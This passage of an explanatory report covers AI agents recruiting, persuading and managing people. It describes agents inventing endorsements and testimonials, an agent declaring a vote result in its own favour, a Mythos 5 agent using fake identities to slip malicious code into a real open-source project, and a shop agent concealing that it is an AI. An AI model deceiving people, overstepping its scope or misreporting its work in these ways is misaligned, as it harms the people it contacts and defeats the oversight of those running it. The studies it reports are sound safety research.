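Tekofsky acknowledges how much people helped the agents. The agents chose the topic and the survey service, wrote the questions and recruitment messages, and tried many other ways of finding participants. The organisers set the goal, paid for the account, had the false promises removed and suggested the two channels that worked best. The case shows that agents could recruit dozens of strangers with light prompting, but it gives little reason to think that they would have corrected the false promises unprompted.

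### Unsolicited email from the Village

Village agents dealt with outsiders both before and after the experiment. In an earlier season, when viewers could still write in the chat, the agents organised an event for people. Viewers called for a vote on whether o3 should remain in charge, and o3 announced a result in its own favour without checking the count. Claude 3.7 Sonnet looked up the count and found that 9 of 13 votes were against o3 (Tekofsky, *What Do We Tell the Humans?*).

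The same article reports that during a two-week period after the experiment, four Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists. They were promoting a daily puzzle game and a tool that checks whether people qualify for benefits. Most of the emails contained false statements. The agents had also made up most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached a person.

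Heifer International, an anti-poverty charity, sent two replies declining to use the benefits tool. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that the charity had declined, but falsely added that it had "validated" the tool. The claim grew over dozens of emails, until Opus 4.1 was writing that Heifer was deploying the tool around the world. Opus 4.1 had recorded the refusal in its own notes, next to Sonnet 4.5's claim. The agents also invented teacher testimonials and player counts for the puzzle game.

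Tekofsky found no passage in the agents' reasoning that stated an intention to lie. Intention makes little difference to the people who read the emails, or to a charity that was named as an endorser although it had refused. It matters more to anyone trying to prevent a repeat, because a monitor that searches an agent's reasoning for plans to deceive would have found nothing.

These numbers are not enough to rank the models. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote seven emails, all accurate, and GPT-5 wrote seven that included made-up endorsements. The Claude agents sent far more, and most of them began inventing things about the puzzle game only after five to ten emails. Gemini may have stopped before its claims would have become inaccurate too.

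On Christmas Day 2025 the organisers gave the agents the goal of doing random acts of kindness. A Claude agent sent a thank-you message to Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go, who replied angrily in public. According to the Village's own summary, quoted in the It's FOSS article *Co-Creator of Go Language is Rightly Furious*, the agents sent "hundreds of unsolicited emails to famous programmers", and Dan Abramov and Guido van Rossum also complained. After those complaints, the agents began designing a service that people would have to opt into.

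Adam Binksmith, Sage's director, acknowledged that Pike had had "a strong negative experience". Gizmodo reported that he defended the project by saying it is useful to observe how agents pursue open-ended goals. The observation has some value, because a goal that sounds harmless led the agents to email strangers without being told to. But the recipients had not agreed to take part, and the organisers already had evidence from the benefits tool and the puzzle game that their agents sent mass email.

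The organisers have since told the agents not to send unsolicited email, according to an undated update to Tekofsky's article. A technical block on messages to new addresses would not rely on the agents to comply, as this instruction does, but it would also prevent much of the behaviour the Village exists to observe.

### The software maintainer in a British security test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests what advanced AI models can do, including whether they could help with cyberattacks. In July 2026 it asked agents to find protected information in a cyber range, a simulated computer network built for such tests. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. Within about an hour, AISI had stopped every run and isolated the machines.

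AISI's *Incident Report*, published a week later, covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project, a program whose code anyone can read and propose changes to.

The project was unrelated to the test, but the agent had found it in an internet search and mistakenly linked the two. The agent researched the project's maintainer, who decides which proposed changes to accept, and created several false identities to press for approval. It also wrote to the maintainer and a second developer under invented names. The whole attempt lasted 34 hours, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026).

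AISI credits a human maintainer with catching the code. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, which draws on reporting by Reuters, gives more credit to a bystander, Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas. Demir warned in the project's public discussion that the proposal contained malware. The agent denied it and altered the proposal. A second false identity then joined the discussion and claimed to have reviewed the code independently.

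Demir did not know he was arguing with software, and told Reuters that the replies from the two accounts had made him doubt his conclusion. He then ran the code in an isolated environment, used Claude to help examine it, and confirmed that he had been right. The maintainer refused the change.

AISI has found no resulting harm in the real world, but people outside the test faced some risk. *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026) describes a diagram from the technical report showing that the agent briefly had access to the isolated environment in which a suspicious member of the public was testing some of its code. AISI concedes that several attempts failed only because people were vigilant. Demir had the skill to check the code and the persistence to do so after two apparent strangers had contradicted him, which is a lot to expect of a passer-by.

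AISI's choices made the episode possible. It had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which block dangerous requests in the public versions. It had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, and no system monitored the runs in real time. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that the challenge had no solution within the permitted scope.

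Willison considers the outcome "entirely unsurprising" under these conditions. That is fair as a criticism of the precautions, but open access explains how the agent could reach strangers, not why it deceived them. AISI adds that agents behaved this way even in some runs where they had the instructions needed to solve the challenge as intended. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), Anthropic responded that the incident pointed to a need for broader discussion of how to evaluate such agents safely.

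### Whether the agent treated the people as real

At first AISI could not tell whether the agent recognised it was dealing with real people. The agent's written reasoning was inconsistent on this point. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes a passage in which the agent judged that the website hosting the project was probably real, but the agent apparently then treated the developers as characters in the exercise.

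In October, an AISI team examined the question by recreating the situation just before the agent submitted its code (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*). They replaced the internet with a simulator so that nothing the model did could reach anyone. They then edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test.

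With about four additions, Mythos 5 more often than not answered correctly, when the researchers asked it directly, that continuing would harm a real person and was out of scope. But even with all 16 additions, it continued in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

So a simple mistake about who was real does not fully explain what happened. Järviniemi and colleagues propose that the model engaged in "motivated reasoning", because its unsound arguments always supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which allowed it to carry on. They have only indirect evidence for this cause, since they lack details of how Anthropic trained the model. They have stronger evidence for the practical finding that an agent may answer a question about harm correctly and still not act on that answer during a long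 task.

### From single cases to rates

AISI attributes 17 of the 19 actions to Mythos 5 and the other two to a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which leaves nine affected runs for Mythos 5.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

These percentages describe one test and are weak evidence even about the models in it. The Hacker News points out that AISI has not established that the models worked under the same conditions. The runs also influenced one another, because one agent left public messages and reusable accounts that later agents found and used. Most of the 19 actions came from a single agent's sustained effort, so they are not 19 independent events.

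Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated security challenges to measure how often models behave like this, and tested eight models on them. In each challenge, the model had a permitted target and a summary of its failed attempts. They recorded how often the model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and examined the reasons it gave when it did not.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for not going ahead |
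|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The zero for GPT-5.5 is less reassuring than the zero for Opus 5.5, because a model that holds back when an attack looks difficult may go ahead when it looks easy. The low figures for the newer Anthropic models have a different weakness. Those models often suspected that the researchers were testing their alignment (whether they act as intended), and may have behaved well for that reason. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of such a test in only 2% of its runs.

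The figure for GPT-6 Astra is also hard to interpret because in 89% of runs the model's reasoning correctly identified the results it was seeing as fabricated. Its conduct was out of scope regardless, but it may act differently with people it takes to be real.

Anthropic ran its own analysis by replaying the original transcript from a chosen point. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari) reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. The replays measure what a model does in a situation already known to have gone wrong. AISI's 60% comes from scenarios built to resemble that situation, again with the safety filters off. Neither figure measures how often an agent in ordinary use would reach such a situation.

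Known cases are an unreliable guide to how often agents deceive people, because deception attracts more attention than honesty but can also go undetected. ARC Evals had not expected its TaskRabbit excerpt to attract so much attention, and a version in which the model answered honestly would hardly have made the news. Tekofsky's article mentions Gemini's seven accurate emails only briefly, while much of it is about the invented endorsements. AISI discovered its incident because of unusual network traffic, and an agent that deceived someone by ordinary email might have gone unnoticed. AISI has since searched about 40,000 transcripts of earlier evaluations for similar conduct.

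The British test and the follow-up studies ran without filters that the public versions have, so their rates cannot be assumed to apply to those versions. The Village used off-the-shelf models, so no special configuration is needed to explain its false promises and invented endorsements.

Collecting more cases does not show how often such incidents happen. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) sorts documented failures by mechanism, including cases in which a person takes a harmful step because they relied too heavily on an agent's deceptive or mistaken output. The registry states that its index is not an estimate of real-world risk. To estimate that risk for people whom agents contact, researchers would also need to know how many agents can send messages or hire workers, and how many of their contacts cause no problems.

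## Controlled trials of whether people do what an AI system asks

In a randomised trial, researchers assign people at random to receive a request from either an AI system or a person. If the two groups respond differently, the source of the request is the likely reason. Case reports don't allow this comparison. An AI agent can use people as instruments only if they comply, can do the task, and don't object when something is wrong, perhaps because they don't notice. Researchers have tested each of these conditions, but mostly one at a time and with participants they recruited themselves.

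### Unethical instructions from AI and human supervisors

Management researchers ran four online experiments on whether people follow a discriminatory instruction, and analysed the answers of 1,701 participants. In the first experiment, participants played a human resources officer who had to recommend a pay cut of between $0 and $5,000 for a single parent earning $38,500 a year. After they chose a figure, their supervisor told them to cut the salary by $4,151, saying that single parents miss more work, and they gave a final figure. The researchers randomly assigned each participant a supervisor, either a human personnel specialist or an AI program called CompNet. In the story, the supervisor controlled the officer's evaluations and promotions.

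The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the instruction:

adherence = (final choice − first choice) / (instruction − first choice)

A person who ignores the supervisor scores 0, and one who follows the instruction exactly scores 1. The effect size in the last column is Cohen's d, the difference between the averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. By convention 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

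| Experiment | People analysed | Adherence to AI | Adherence to human | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pay cut | 491 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| 2. Pay cut, two kinds of AI | 443 | 0.27 for both | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| 3. Pay cut, two kinds of human | 447 | 0.27 | 0.42 (empathetic), 0.26 (unempathetic) | 0.44 for the empathetic human; no significant difference for the other |
| 4. Bonus for another participant | 320 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.29 |

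The researchers argue that people follow an AI supervisor less because they see less of a mind in it, meaning less ability to plan and to feel. The third experiment supports this, because a human supervisor with little empathy or foresight got no more adherence than the AI did. The second experiment fits less well. Participants credited an AI with more of a mind when it had a human name, a human-sounding voice and a supposed capacity for emotion, but they followed it no more closely.

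The fourth experiment used what participants believed was real money instead of a story. Each person recommended a bonus of up to 100 cents for a partner, whom the researchers described as an unemployed single parent. The supervisor then told them by chat message to recommend 8 cents, saying that parents of young children are often tired. With average adherence, someone who first proposed 50 cents would lower it to about 38 cents under the AI supervisor and 33 cents under the human one. The researchers later told participants about the deception and paid everyone the same bonus.

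So the AI supervisor had less influence than the human one, but it still had some, and in the last case it moved people about three-tenths of the way towards treating a stranger unfairly. Some people might have changed their figure without being told to, and the experiments had no group that reconsidered without instruction to test this.

People may be reluctant to follow an AI supervisor for reasons other than morality. In six other scenario experiments, with 1,642 people, participants were also less willing to follow an AI supervisor than a human one when the recommendation was ethical. They worried less about what the AI would think of them than about what a human would. If that is the reason, the gap could shrink on a platform such as Prolific, where workers have reason to fear rejection by software.

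Psychologists at SWPS University in Poland found a similar gap in 2025 in a laboratory experiment. Participants did the dull task of changing the extensions of computer files, and either a human experimenter or a humanoid robot called Pepper urged them to continue whenever they paused for more than ten seconds. The university puts obedience at 63% for the robot and 75% for the human. Participants supervised by the robot changed 224 files on average, compared with 355 for those supervised by the human.

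They also averaged 82 seconds per file rather than 23. A few very slow participants probably raised that average, since 224 files at that speed would take about five hours. The university gives no sample size, so the precision of the 12-point gap in obedience is unclear.

A preprint, *When Humans Obey AI*, comes closer to working for an AI agent because a real language model gave the orders. In the last of its six studies, a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o acted as the experimenter and told participants to cheat in a die-rolling task. Participants who scored higher on a questionnaire about deferring to AI behaved more dishonestly. The study compared more deferential people with less deferential ones, so it does not show whether a human experimenter would have got more or less cheating.

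Dishonest plans may still be harder to carry out with human workers than with software. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* summarises research in which people delegated a task to either a machine or another person. The machines, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were far more likely than people to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Those delegating also asked for more cheating when they could set the machine a general goal, as operators usually do with an agent, instead of giving it explicit instructions.

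### Persuasion without authority

An agent that hires strangers seldom has a supervisor's authority over them, but it can try to persuade them. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four experiments covering 18,978 typed conversations with 6,923 people.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI or a human for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The table shows how many points each group of human persuaders added to participants' agreement, relative to the control group.

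| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Basic pay per hour | Shift in agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Prolific users | 132 | None | £12 | 4.7 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | Three hours of practice in the tournament | £24 | 7.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice of the topics | £140 | 6.9 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | Eight hours of paid research, some practice | £30 | 8.3 points |
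| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | Sixteen hours of paid research in total, seven of practice | £30 | 9.7 points |

The AI systems produced a shift of about 13 points and beat every group by 4 to 8 points. The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the topics themselves. All groups except the ordinary Prolific users also competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They used more facts afterwards, but their one-point improvement could easily be due to chance.

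The AI's advantage came largely from volume. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, the number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI did no better than the coached debaters. An agent that recruits by short message, such as a brief job advertisement, has little room to use this advantage.

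In the fourth experiment, participants had a conversation of about ten minutes and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised money for that charity for years. They increased donations by 6.6 pence per person relative to the control group, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 increased them by 21.3 pence. The difference was 14.7 pence (95% confidence interval 11.3 to 18.1).

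The canvassers had to type their appeals and could not copy and paste, so the result does not show that they would lose when canvassing in person.

When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give. But an agent doesn't need a lasting effect to get someone to do one thing the same day.

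### From opinions to actions

Changing people's opinions is rather different from getting them to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models talk to 14,779 British adults, each about one of eight real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Signing required going to a separate website and entering a name and email address. The conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

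The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Across the 15 versions in the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was only 0.05. Supplying facts about the issue worked well for changing opinions but was the weakest of eight strategies for getting signatures. It still raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for the best strategy, which combined all the others, so the choice of strategy mattered less than whether people had the conversation at all.

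The effect on actions came mainly from people who already supported the cause, while the effect on opinions came mainly from people who did not. These experiments are therefore better evidence that an AI can get supporters to act than that it can get people to act against their own views.

The researchers also included a small test of effort, in which participants could click the screen up to 100 times to generate more money for the organisation behind the petition. Those who had talked to the persuasive AI made only 2.3 more clicks on average, and the difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out one of the eight petitions. These results suggest that an AI agent will usually have to pay strangers for an afternoon's work, as opposed to a signature that takes a minute.

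### Whether people could carry out a skilled task

People willing to follow an agent's instructions may lack the skill to carry them out. This is seldom a problem with errands such as photographing a shopfront, but it can be with work that requires training. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could make up for missing laboratory experience, because of concerns that the models might help beginners misuse biology.

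The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 with 153 people, most of them undergraduates with little laboratory experience. Researchers randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. They worked without human guidance in 39 sessions of four hours each. The models ran without safety filters.

Four people with language models (5.2%) and five people with only the internet (6.6%) completed the core sequence of tasks. The estimated difference is imprecise because so few people succeeded. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so access to the models could have considerably raised or lowered the success rate.

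Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all the tasks, using an analysis they devised afterwards. They estimated that language models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, which would mean no effect. The group with language models got further on average, and for 21 of the 22 steps tracked, more of its members reached the step. On one task, 69% of them succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance.

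The language models gave usable step-by-step instructions for some tasks but often got specific details wrong in others. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, and those with language models thought less of the models' help as the weeks went by.

This result may understate what an agent could achieve through people. The models dated from mid-2025, and later ones are considerably more capable. The participants also had to work out what to ask, whereas an agent can decide the next step itself, ask for a photograph and correct mistakes. An agent with a budget could also hire someone who already has the skill. But the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and eight weeks of practice, which would be hard for an agent to provide for a stranger.

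### Whether people know that they are dealing with an AI

A person can ask whether a customer is software, as the TaskRabbit worker did, but whether they get a true answer depends a good deal on the operator's instructions to the model. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025) tested 16 models told to act as a neurosurgeon. They disclosed that they were AI in only about 23% of cases, although they almost always did so without such a role.

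Telling the models to put honesty first raised the disclosure rate to only 26%, and describing the role as play-acting lowered it to 12%. Explicit permission to say they were AI worked much better, raising disclosure from 23% to 64% in a check on 14 of the models. The models could evidently admit to being AI while playing a part.

*Disclosure By Design* (2026) found that longer descriptions of a character also made models less likely to disclose, even when the description did not mention the question. Directly instructing models from the voice technology company Hume to disclose when asked made them more likely to do so when people typed, but made almost no difference when people spoke. An agent that hires by telephone may therefore need a safeguard outside the model, such as a recorded announcement before the call.

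*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports a trial of whether disclosure changes how people respond to a persuasive chatbot. One group received no notice, a second saw a prominent statement that they were talking to an AI, and a third saw that statement together with the chatbot's aim to persuade and its instructions. Opinions shifted by 13.1 points in the group told only that they were talking to an AI, practically the same as in the group given no notice. That statement alone also made no meaningful difference to how warmly people felt towards the chatbot or how manipulated they felt. Adding the aim and the instructions cut the shift to 6.3 points.

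Hackenburg and Wagner's team did not tell participants whether their partner was human or AI, or ask them to guess. The disclosure trial suggests that withholding this information had little effect on persuasion. It also suggests that a law requiring AI systems to disclose that they are AI would leave most of their influence in place unless it also required them to disclose the purpose of the conversation.

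In the supervisor experiments, by contrast, all participants knew whether their supervisor was an AI, and they followed it less closely if it was. One possible reason for the difference is that a boss's influence depends partly on who the boss is, while an argument persuades through its content. If so, disclosing that an agent is an AI would weaken its orders somewhat more than its arguments. No trial described here has compared the two directly.

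### Whether people notice mistakes

People can know that instructions come from software and still be unable to tell whether they are right. In the donation and policy experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues checked the persuaders' factual claims and asked participants whether their partner had lied or made things up. Their answers were almost unrelated to the share of claims that were inaccurate (correlation 0.05). Participants also felt they had learned a lot from false claims, just as they did from true ones.

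People can defer to a robot's bad advice even when the stakes seem high. UC Merced's *Study: People Facing Life-or-Death Choice Put Too Much Trust in AI* describes a simulated drone operation in which participants tried to avoid killing civilians. They made a choice, heard a robot's opinion and then chose again. Their first choices were right about 70% of the time, but after they heard the robot's unreliable advice, their final choices were right only about 50% of the time. The researchers had shown them pictures of civilians and of the aftermath of a strike beforehand, and interviews indicated that they took the decisions seriously.

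The maintainer and the student who resisted an agent in the British security test were better placed than the participants in the drone simulation, because they could examine the code. The drone participants had only their memory and a confident second opinion. A hired worker who has to follow an instruction at an unfamiliar site, with nothing to check it against, may be in a position closer to theirs.

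### What changes when an agent hires strangers

In the pay-cut and bonus experiments, people were told to penalise someone for being a single parent, so they could see that the instruction was wrong. An agent may instead divide a harmful job so that each worker sees only a harmless part. For example, one person buys an item, another carries it and a third leaves it at an address. The resistance measured in those experiments would offer little protection here, because none of the workers would see anything to object to. This can happen without deliberate deception, since an agent that hires people for single errands may have no reason to explain the rest of the job.

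Payment also changes who takes part. Everyone in these trials had agreed to join a study and was randomly assigned a request, whereas marketplace workers choose their jobs from a list. The agent therefore deals only with people who are already fairly willing, and the petition results suggest that such people are the easiest to persuade to act.

An agent can also ask more people until one agrees. If each person agrees with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* people agrees is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At the obedience rates from the Polish laboratory, a robot that asked three people would have a 95% chance of finding one who agreed, and a human would have a 98% chance, so the gap between them would shrink to about three percentage points. Even if only one person in 20 would accept a dubious errand, an agent that asked 50 people would have a 92% chance of finding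 someone to do it.

Asking more people also raises the chance that someone reports the agent. If one person in 50 would report the request, asking 50 people gives a 64% chance of at least one report. Whether a report protects anyone depends on how quickly somebody acts on it, because an agent that needs only one worker may have found one by then.

These trials are weaker evidence about how people respond to a long series of requests. In the Polish experiment, people slowed down on a boring task under a robot's supervision, which suggests that an agent might struggle to keep workers going by encouragement alone. But as far as the university's account indicates, the participants had no wages to lose by working slowly. In the petition experiments, commitment escalation, which leads people from small commitments to larger ones, raised signing by 20.6 points, but within one short conversation.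 None of these trials tested a worker who has done nine harmless jobs for the same customer over several weeks and has a rating and a regular income to protect when the tenth looks wrong.

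## Laboratories, shops and marketplaces where AI systems assign the work

AI systems also assign work outside trials, and how easily a person can question an instruction depends on the job. A scientist who receives a proposed experiment can judge it and decline to run it. Someone who takes a $10 errand from a website may know only what is in the listing. Shop staff fall in between, because they know the shop but depend on their wages.

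### Robin and the scientists who ran its experiments

Robin is a system of several AI agents that proposes biological experiments and analyses the results, while scientists do the laboratory work in between. *Robin* (2025), the preprint that introduced the system, describes it as the first to automate both the proposals and the analysis. Robin's developers asked it to find new treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, an eye disease that gradually destroys central vision.

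The cycle started from published research. Robin proposed using drugs that block an enzyme called Rho kinase to help cells of the retinal pigment epithelium engulf and clear debris. This layer supports the eye's light-sensing cells. After compounds were tested on cells in the laboratory, an agent called Finch analysed the measurements, and the results informed the next round. The most potent compound tested was ripasudil.

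Scientists could refuse or correct the system at several points. They set the goal, and someone in the laboratory had to carry out each test, so they could leave out a compound or reject a pointless or unsafe procedure. They could also repeat a measurement that looked wrong before the software built on it. In the analysis, Finch relied heavily on prompts from experts in the field to produce reliable results. These corrections require training that the beginners in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial did not have.

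The discovery does not show how often the scientists rejected or corrected a proposal. The result is also early, since it comes from cells and not patients. Other researchers had already suggested Rho kinase inhibitors for the wet form of the disease. Robin's contribution was to propose them for the dry form because of their effect on clearing debris.

### A shop with an agent as manager

Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents in real businesses, lets agents hire and direct staff. It previously worked with Anthropic on Project Vend, in which Claude ran a vending machine in Anthropic's office and Andon Labs staff did the physical work. On 1 April 2026 the company opened Andon Market, a San Francisco boutique that sells books, candles and games and is managed by an agent called Luna.

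Luna runs on Anthropic's Claude models. According to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026), it was given $100,000, internet access and a company credit card, and told to open a shop and make a profit. It chose the stock, advertised jobs on Indeed and interviewed about 20 people in video calls of 5 to 15 minutes. In SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026), Lukas Petersson, one of the founders, said that people had helped with the lease and permits.

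Fortune (2026) reports that the agent, Luna, hired two full-time workers, but that Andon Labs is their legal employer and employs them with guaranteed pay and full legal protection. By August Luna had hired three people, one of them part-time, according to Pirate Wires' *The First Human Fired by AI*. Andon Labs still owes the staff their wages if the shop loses money, which matters because the shop's balance fell from $100,000 to $61,186 in about five months.

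SFist reports that Luna began its interviews with the two people it hired without telling them that an AI would be their only boss. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Andon Market opens in San Francisco* adds that the agent disclosed what it was only when pressed, for example when a candidate asked it to turn on its camera, and that it treated suppliers the same way. One employee, Felix Johnson, had a chance to decline only because he asked. He told a television reporter that during the hiring process he had asked whether he would ever speak to a human, and Luna had replied no.

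The agent also failed to schedule anyone for opening day. It contacted its new employees, and one came in at the last minute. A human manager could make the same mistake, but here the staff had to make up for a weakness in the software's memory.

*On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's voice, lists staff schedules among dozens of daily decisions, most of them made without human input. Problems such as broken tools go to a group the post calls the Board. The post is an agent's description of its own work, and agents in the AI Village have invented endorsements, so readers have good reason to want the logs as well.

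### Who dismissed the late employee

In August 2026 Andon Labs announced that Luna had dismissed an employee for repeated lateness. People started the process and carried out the decision, though headlines called it the first time an AI had fired a person.

An employee at a store managed by Luna, an AI agent, had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had written an attendance policy and then forgotten it. After several months, staff at Andon Labs told Luna to search its memory for its policies and consider whether the employee was still a good fit. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Boss Fires Employee for Being Late 17 Out of 23 Shifts*, Luna first recommended a formal warning, and recommended dismissal only after the staff asked it to think more carefully about whether the person suited the job. The staff then reviewed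 the recommendation and acted on it.

Repeating the question may have suggested to Luna that its first answer was wrong, so the episode does not show what Luna would have decided alone. Andon Labs replayed the situation with seven models and says most models would have made the same decision, according to its announcement quoted in NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store*. If the replays also repeated the question, they have the same weakness.

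The company's part in the dismissal also went beyond its stated policy. Ynet's *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reports that people at Andon Labs intervene only when the agent makes an illegal or unethical decision. But the staff stepped in when the agent tolerated an employee's lateness, which was not an illegal decision.

Petersson argues that the agent was no harsher than a human boss, who would have dismissed the employee much sooner. A later incident fits this view. In July an employee warned Luna of a half-hour delay and then opened the shop 91 minutes late, and the agent recorded "no issue". But this leniency leaves staff unable to tell which rules the agent will remember and apply. Ynet also reports that other workers found having an AI manager "nauseating and disgusting".

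The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026) lists further complaints about Luna, including that it lied about the shop, watched employees and tried to hire someone in Afghanistan because of a system error. The entry is an AI-generated summary, so it is weaker evidence than the accounts of the hiring and the dismissal.

### Baristas who corrected their manager

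In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm, where an agent called Mona handles hiring and stock while people make and serve the coffee. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* reports that Mona runs on Google's Gemini. According to Fortune, the café's lead agent advertised for a barista, screened applications, interviewed people by phone and made offers.

The baristas soon found mistakes in Mona's orders. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's account, in which Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the baristas objected, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put its strangest purchases on a shelf in view of customers and called it the "Hall of Shame".

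These workers could correct their AI manager because they knew the kitchen and could see what was wrong. They also seem to have felt free to make fun of it, perhaps partly because everyone knew the café was an experiment. Staff in an ordinary business might be more careful about mocking the system that sets their hours.

Both businesses belong to a company that exists to test agents and is responsible for the wages and the rent in San Francisco. By early May the café had sold about $5,700 worth of goods and had less than $5,000 of its original budget left. The two cases show that an agent can recruit and direct a few employees when a company supports it, but not how many ordinary employers would allow this.

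### How an agent hires someone through RentAHuman

RentAHuman is a marketplace where an AI agent can hire a person without such a company in between. Alexander Liteplo, a software engineer, and Patricia Tani opened it on 1 February 2026. *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* (Becher, 2026) describes how a job proceeds.

A developer connects an agent to the site through an ordinary API or the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting language models to outside tools. The agent can then search workers' profiles by location and hourly rate. If it finds a suitable person, it sends them a message. Otherwise it posts a bounty with instructions and chooses among the applicants.

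RentAHuman holds the payment in escrow until the job is done. The worker proves completion, usually by uploading a photograph with a record of the time or place. If the agent accepts the proof, the site releases the money as cryptocurrency, as platform credit or through the payment company Stripe.

An agent can therefore choose a worker, write the instructions and judge the result without anyone else reading the exchange. RentAHuman's homepage also invites people to post a task themselves and either choose a worker or let an agent choose. The site advertises a way to "collect human data on autopilot", which could make some of its workers research participants.

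When the agent and the worker disagree about payment, the people behind the agent may have to resolve it. Futurism's *Liberation Day* describes a job in March 2026 in which Karim Alejandro Vazquez Alvarez released a lobster into the sea and filmed it for an agent called Klawfman. The agent's account announced that $270 had left escrow, but Alvarez wrote that he had worked for two days without being paid. Klawfman's operators said they had sent the money but that something might have gone wrong on the site. They had also helped the agent, so the job was not fully automated.

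### Many workers, little work

RentAHuman's worker numbers grew quickly. The News International's *Rent-a-Human lets AI agents hire people for real world tasks* reported early figures of more than 81,000 workers and about 80 active agents. By July, sign-ups had passed 776,000, according to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), and the company has since claimed more than 787,000 profiles on its homepage. These are all the company's own counts. A sign-up shows interest or curiosity, and JURIST's commentator registered mostly out of curiosity.

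Reporters found far more registered workers than jobs. In March, Becher counted more than 590,000 registered people and 11,300 active bounties, or about 50 people per bounty. Tani put the number of completed jobs at more than 5,500. If that is correct and each job went to a different person, fewer than one in 100 registered workers had completed a job.

Individual listings also attracted more applicants than they needed. Gadget Review's *Rent-a-Human* describes a $40 job to collect a parcel in San Francisco that drew 30 applicants but was still unfinished two days later. The marketplace's best-known job, holding a sign in public, was in effect a contest that paid only three people.

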